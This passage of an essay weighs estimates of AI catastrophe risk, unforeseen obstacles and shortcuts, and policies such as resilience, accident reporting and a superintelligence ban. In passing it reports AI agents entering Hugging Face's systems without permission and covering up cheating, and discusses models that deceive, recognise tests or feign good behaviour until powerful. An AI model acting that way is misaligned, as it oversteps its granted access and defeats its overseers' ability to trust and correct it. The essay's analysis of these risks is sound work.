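The obstacle is twice as likely as the shortcut, but the overall risk hardly changes, because the obstacle lowers it by 8 percentage points and the shortcut raises it by 15. To get a much lower figure, a critic needs a reason to think obstacles are far more likely than shortcuts. If the obstacle had a 70 per cent chance and the shortcut 10 per cent, the overall risk would be about 6 per cent. Even if the obstacle were certain, the risk would still be 2 per cent.

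It is also easy to count unknown obstacles twice. If someone's 10 per cent estimate already allows for them, they can't lower it again because an obstacle will probably turn up. Similarly, in early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, so they thought it about 98 per cent likely that enough further measurements would rule out a collision. That was no reason to lower the 2 per cent, because it was the same estimate stated another way.

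How far surprises move an estimate also depends on where it starts. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of an obstacle that divides the odds of catastrophe by five, a 30 per cent chance of a shortcut that multiplies them by five, and a 40 per cent chance of neither:

| Risk if there are no surprises | Risk after allowing for surprises |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 85% |
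| 99% | 98% |

These surprises push very low and very high risks towards the middle, because a very low risk has little room to fall and a very high one has little room to rise. This depends on measuring surprises by their effect on the odds. If they moved the risk up or down by equal numbers of percentage points, the average wouldn't change. Ignorance is therefore a fair reason to doubt anyone who is almost sure that AI will kill us, and equally anyone who is almost sure that it won't.

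The podcaster Prakash Narayanan (not the Narayanan who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*) is in the second group. In a debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira, which Shapira published as *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, he put the chance of doom by that year at "literally zero". Yet he says he expects recursive self-improvement within a year and events far crazier than the Hugging Face attack, and he gives a 5 per cent chance that every human body will have been replaced with silicon by 2050. Since he expects so many surprises, he has little basis for completely ruling out a catastrophic one.

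### Does ignorance mean fifty-fifty?

If ignorance doesn't justify a probability near zero, one way to choose a figure is to start from what other people think, as Logan Zoellner does in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*. He takes 13 per cent from a prediction market, where people bet on future events, and allows the arguments for catastrophe one "bit" of evidence, which he says raises the probability to 30 per cent. One bit doubles the odds, so the result should be about 23 per cent. His own range is 2 to 20 per cent.

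One of his readers agreed that the arguments for doom were incomplete or bad, but thought the arguments for survival were "equally incomplete and bad". No species has designed something smarter than itself, so the reader had no similar cases to estimate the odds from and started from about a 50 per cent chance of doom.

If we give each possible outcome an equal chance, the probability of catastrophe depends on how we list the outcomes, and ignorance gives us no reason to prefer one list over another. If the list is "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the probability is 50 per cent. If the possibilities are that AI kills everyone, that AI rules over us, and that people stay in charge, the probability of catastrophe is two-thirds. We could also divide up the good outcomes and get a low figure.

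Narayanan and Kapoor would reject all these figures. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they explain that a sound probability estimate needs either a record of similar events, as with car insurance, or an exact model, as with poker. AI risk has neither, so estimates of it are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason not to treat anyone's percentage as a measurement. But it doesn't favour the low estimates, and people still have to decide what to do about the risk.

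Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that the risk might turn out to be zero and that research could help us find out. The asteroid was a speculative risk in this sense, but nuclear war isn't, because further observations are unlikely to show that it can't happen. A speculative risk can still be large, so the label doesn't imply that catastrophe is unlikely. It is a reason to do more research.

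### Why critics expect more obstacles than shortcuts

Critics do offer reasons to think surprises will mostly make catastrophe less likely. Williams begins with what he calls default scepticism, the principle that "crazy things rarely happen". He applies it to the belief that AI will soon improve itself, become a superintelligence and transform the world within a few years. This is a sensible starting point, since most predictions of enormous change are wrong, but it doesn't settle the question. Williams himself thinks persuasive arguments and plausible trends support the forecasters.

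People's starting points differ partly because they interpret history differently. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Predicting Long-Term Technological Change* that disputes over whether artificial general intelligence will transform society are mainly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, not about the technology itself. People will expect delays if they think mainly of electricity, and may expect sudden breakthroughs if they think mainly of nuclear weapons.

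Large projects offer more direct evidence of unforeseen obstacles. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why such projects go wrong, collected data on more than 16,000 of them, from dams to computer systems. Only 8.5 per cent met their targets for both cost and time. If surprises helped as often as they hurt, many more should have met both. Planners tend to list the steps they need to take and leave out most of what could interrupt them.

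A scenario such as *AI 2027* is a bit like a plan, so we should expect its dates to be too early. A measured trend is less open to this criticism, because it already includes the effect of obstacles that researchers met during the period it covers. Most of the projects Flyvbjerg studied were late or over budget rather than impossible. Plans to make AI safe will also run into unforeseen obstacles.

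Prakash expects obstacles for economic reasons. He says AI is a "multiplayer game" in which somebody has to pay for every data centre, so no single AI could take control of the future. This is a difficulty for an AI acting alone, but less of one for an AI that makes its owners rich, because they would gladly pay for its data centres.

Ted Nordhaus's colleagues at the Breakthrough Institute have long criticised environmentalists who forecast disaster.

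Nordhaus co-founded the institute, which publishes Breakthrough Journal. The journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* applies the lessons of those disputes to AI. It argues that new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones, and that the measures needed are less sweeping than either side supposes. These lessons are worth knowing, but they come from subjects such as nuclear power and ecological collapse, not from AI. The article says its two writers have no special knowledge of AI, and it still finds reason for concern in how the Hugging Face agents broke their instructions and covered up their cheating.

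Narayanan and Kapoor give the most specific reason, which is that organisations give a machine important work only after it has done well at less important work. They therefore expect a machine without common sense to fail long before anyone trusts it with the world's resources. In their example, a robot is told to get paper clips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order too literally, it might steal them or ignore traffic laws, and its owners would switch it off and redesign it.

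This would catch many faulty machines, but it works only if the machine waits for people to give it access. In July, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems without being given access. A machine could also behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AIs to help detect deception, and that there will be further defences outside the model.

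Whether that is enough depends on how good the tests are. Suppose one model in ten is deceptive and honest models always pass. If a test catches 90 per cent of the deceptive models, only about 1 per cent of those that pass will be deceptive. If models learn to recognise the test and it catches only 20 per cent, the figure is about 8 per cent, so passing is much weaker evidence that a model is honest.

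### Learning from mistakes

The other half of the unforeseen-obstacles argument is that people will correct their course. In 2024 LeCun compared worrying about how to control a superintelligence to worrying in 1925 about how to control airliners that carry hundreds of people across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Nobody could have made such aircraft safe before the jet engine was invented. They are very safe now because of decades of careful engineering rather than a special recipe for safety.

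Engineers learned a lot of this from crashes. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air within three months of each other. Investigators put a Comet's cabin in a tank of water and simulated thousands of flights by raising and lowering the pressure until the metal gave way. The test showed that the cause was metal fatigue, and manufacturers designed later airliners to resist it. Nobody in 1925 could have predicted exactly where a Comet would crack, so LeCun is right that some safety work has to wait until the machine exists.

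The standard reply is that we can learn only from mistakes we survive. Everyone on board both Comets died, but the investigators were safe on the ground, and airlines could stop flying the other Comets. If an AI took permanent control, nobody could investigate and try again. Zoellner's reader made a similar comparison, to people arguing before the engine was invented about whether anyone could survive driving a speedboat at ninety miles an hour. Whether drivers survive depends on the engineering and on how sensibly they drive.

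Another reader answered that nobody wants to buy deadly speedboats, and that governments act against companies that make them. Customers and regulators do push companies to fix dangerous products. But people can easily live without speedboats, whereas a company or army that gives up AI may lose to a rival that keeps it.

LeCun can reply that small failures should come before a fatal one, and so far they have. People survived the Hugging Face attack and could study it. Whether small failures are enough to prevent a fatal one depends on whether they resemble it and whether the people who could act on them find out.

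Aviation is another cautionary example. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. In 1976 NASA set up a confidential system where any pilot could report a near miss.

AI companies have already repeated United's mistake. *AI 185 Preference Cascade* reports that OpenAI had a "Wiki Incident" before the Hugging Face attack and decided not to disclose it. Disclosure might not have prevented the attack, but it would have let others look for the same problem, and the engineering that LeCun admires depended on people sharing their mistakes.

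Popper also thought that people learn mainly by correcting mistakes, so he wanted governments to change society in small steps. If they change everything at once, they can't tell which change caused which result, and they may not be able to go back. His advice supports LeCun if AI develops gradually, but it counts against letting AI improve itself as fast as it can and fixing the problems afterwards.

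### Preparing for what we can't foresee

Popper distinguished between telling people that a typhoon is coming and telling them how to build a shelter that would withstand one. We can do the second without knowing when the next typhoon will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat AI similarly. They advocate resilience, which means acting now to help society limit the damage from unpredictable shocks and recover from them.

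They divide the measures into four groups. The first three should help whatever happens to AI:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press
- building up what governments need for good policy, such as technical experts, research on risks and openness from AI companies
- setting up early warning systems, defences against known dangers, reporting of accidents and protection for whistleblowers

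The fourth group includes releasing powerful models openly and having several regulators instead of one. These measures spread power and let more people defend themselves, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit the same measures might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously for now and being ready to change course. Changing course is hard with an open model, because nobody can take back the copies people have already downloaded.

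Others support resilience for different reasons. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* for making resilience a core part of national strategy. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but concludes that their policies may be right, because slowing down its defences would be too dangerous for a country facing such an unusual technology. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that lasting uncertainty makes it risky for any country to try to dominate the others through AI, which gives all of them a reason to cooperate.

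In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan defended their policy against the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but thought the dangers of AI justified extraordinary government action. They reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that restricting who can have powerful AI would be expensive and wouldn't work for long. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and openly released models are only months behind the best ones. A discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the restrictions altogether.

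That discovery would be an unforeseen shortcut. Kapoor and Narayanan are right to allow for one when they judge a policy, but forecasters can allow for one too. AI also has a physical bottleneck, at least for now, because the largest models need huge numbers of advanced chips. A critic who expects a chip shortage to slow AI down should accept that the same shortage gives governments something to control.

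Kapoor and Narayanan's essay is more convincing about people who misuse AI than about AI that escapes control. They object that restrictions punish companies for what criminals might do with their products. But if a company's own model attacked someone without being told to, the company would be much more directly responsible. Resilience also helps less against catastrophe than against ordinary harm, because a society can't recover from extinction or a permanent loss of control. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, which they recommend, could prevent some disasters, but only those that involve ordering such DNA.

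### Acting before the danger exists

*AI 185 Preference Cascade* reports that US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced an outright ban on superintelligence. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, but governments have banned things that didn't exist before. Britain banned human reproductive cloning in 2001, although nobody had cloned a person. The law made it a crime to place in a woman a human embryo created other than by fertilisation.

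That law was easy to write because it named one physical act. Nobody has found such a clear line for superintelligence. A law could limit the computing power companies use for training, but better training methods might produce the same ability with less. If superintelligence is impossible or far away, a narrow ban would impose little burden, since it would forbid something nobody could do. Most of the burden would come from inspections to enforce the ban and from mistakenly restricting ordinary AI.

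Governments do make such mistakes. In the 1990s the American government restricted the export of encryption software because it might help criminals, and criminally investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan fairly use this as a warning against acting too early.

Acting too late is also dangerous because agreements take time. The United Nations called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1961, and the treaty came into force in 1970. If an agreement on AI took as long, countries would have to start about nine years before they needed it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem of timing as a dilemma. While a technology is new, we don't know enough about its effects to control it well, and by the time we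 do, the technology is much harder to change.

One way to deal with the dilemma is to compare what each policy would achieve if AI met obstacles, what it would achieve if AI found shortcuts, and whether people could reverse it:

| Policy | If obstacles slow AI down | If shortcuts speed it up | Could people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of accidents and near misses | Helps to prevent ordinary failures | Gives some warning | Yes |
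| Screening of DNA orders | Protects against human attackers | Blocks one route to catastrophe | Yes |
| Open release of powerful models | Spreads the benefits and helps defenders | Puts dangerous abilities beyond control | No |
| A ban on superintelligence | Costs little if narrow, more if it restricts ordinary AI | Buys time if countries enforce it | Yes, though governments are often slow to repeal laws |

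The first two are worth having on almost any view. People who disagree about the chance of catastrophe will still disagree about the last two. A critic can reasonably oppose a ban because of what enforcing it would take, but not just because the future is unknown, since that is also the main reason for wanting some protection.

### Speed, scale and direction

Williams reaches a similar conclusion from the sceptics' side. He separates the direction of change in each of the forecasters' main claims from its speed or scale. Someone could agree, for example, that AI will increasingly do AI research and still doubt that this will produce a superintelligence within a few years. He thinks the strongest sceptical arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and change more gradual than the forecasters expect. Williams says that because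 none of these arguments is decisive, sceptics must accept that the forecasters might be right, and society should give that possibility heavy weight when deciding what to do.

His distinction fits most of the obstacles critics have identified. Slow experiments, scarce chips and cautious customers would delay a dangerous AI or limit what it could do at first, but none would make it impossible. A critic who thinks an obstacle will prevent catastrophe altogether needs something stronger, such as proof that superintelligence can't exist or a reliable way to control it.

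Delay can still reduce the risk, because it gives people more time to find and correct mistakes. Zoellner puts the chance of doom at less than 1 per cent if artificial general intelligence arrives after 2040, because he assumes that people would have worked out how to control it after another decade with nearly human-level AI. That is possible, but the extra time would help only if people used it to work on control and the AIs they studied were similar enough to the later, more dangerous ones. It would help less against gradual disempowerment, because people might not notice their mistakes.
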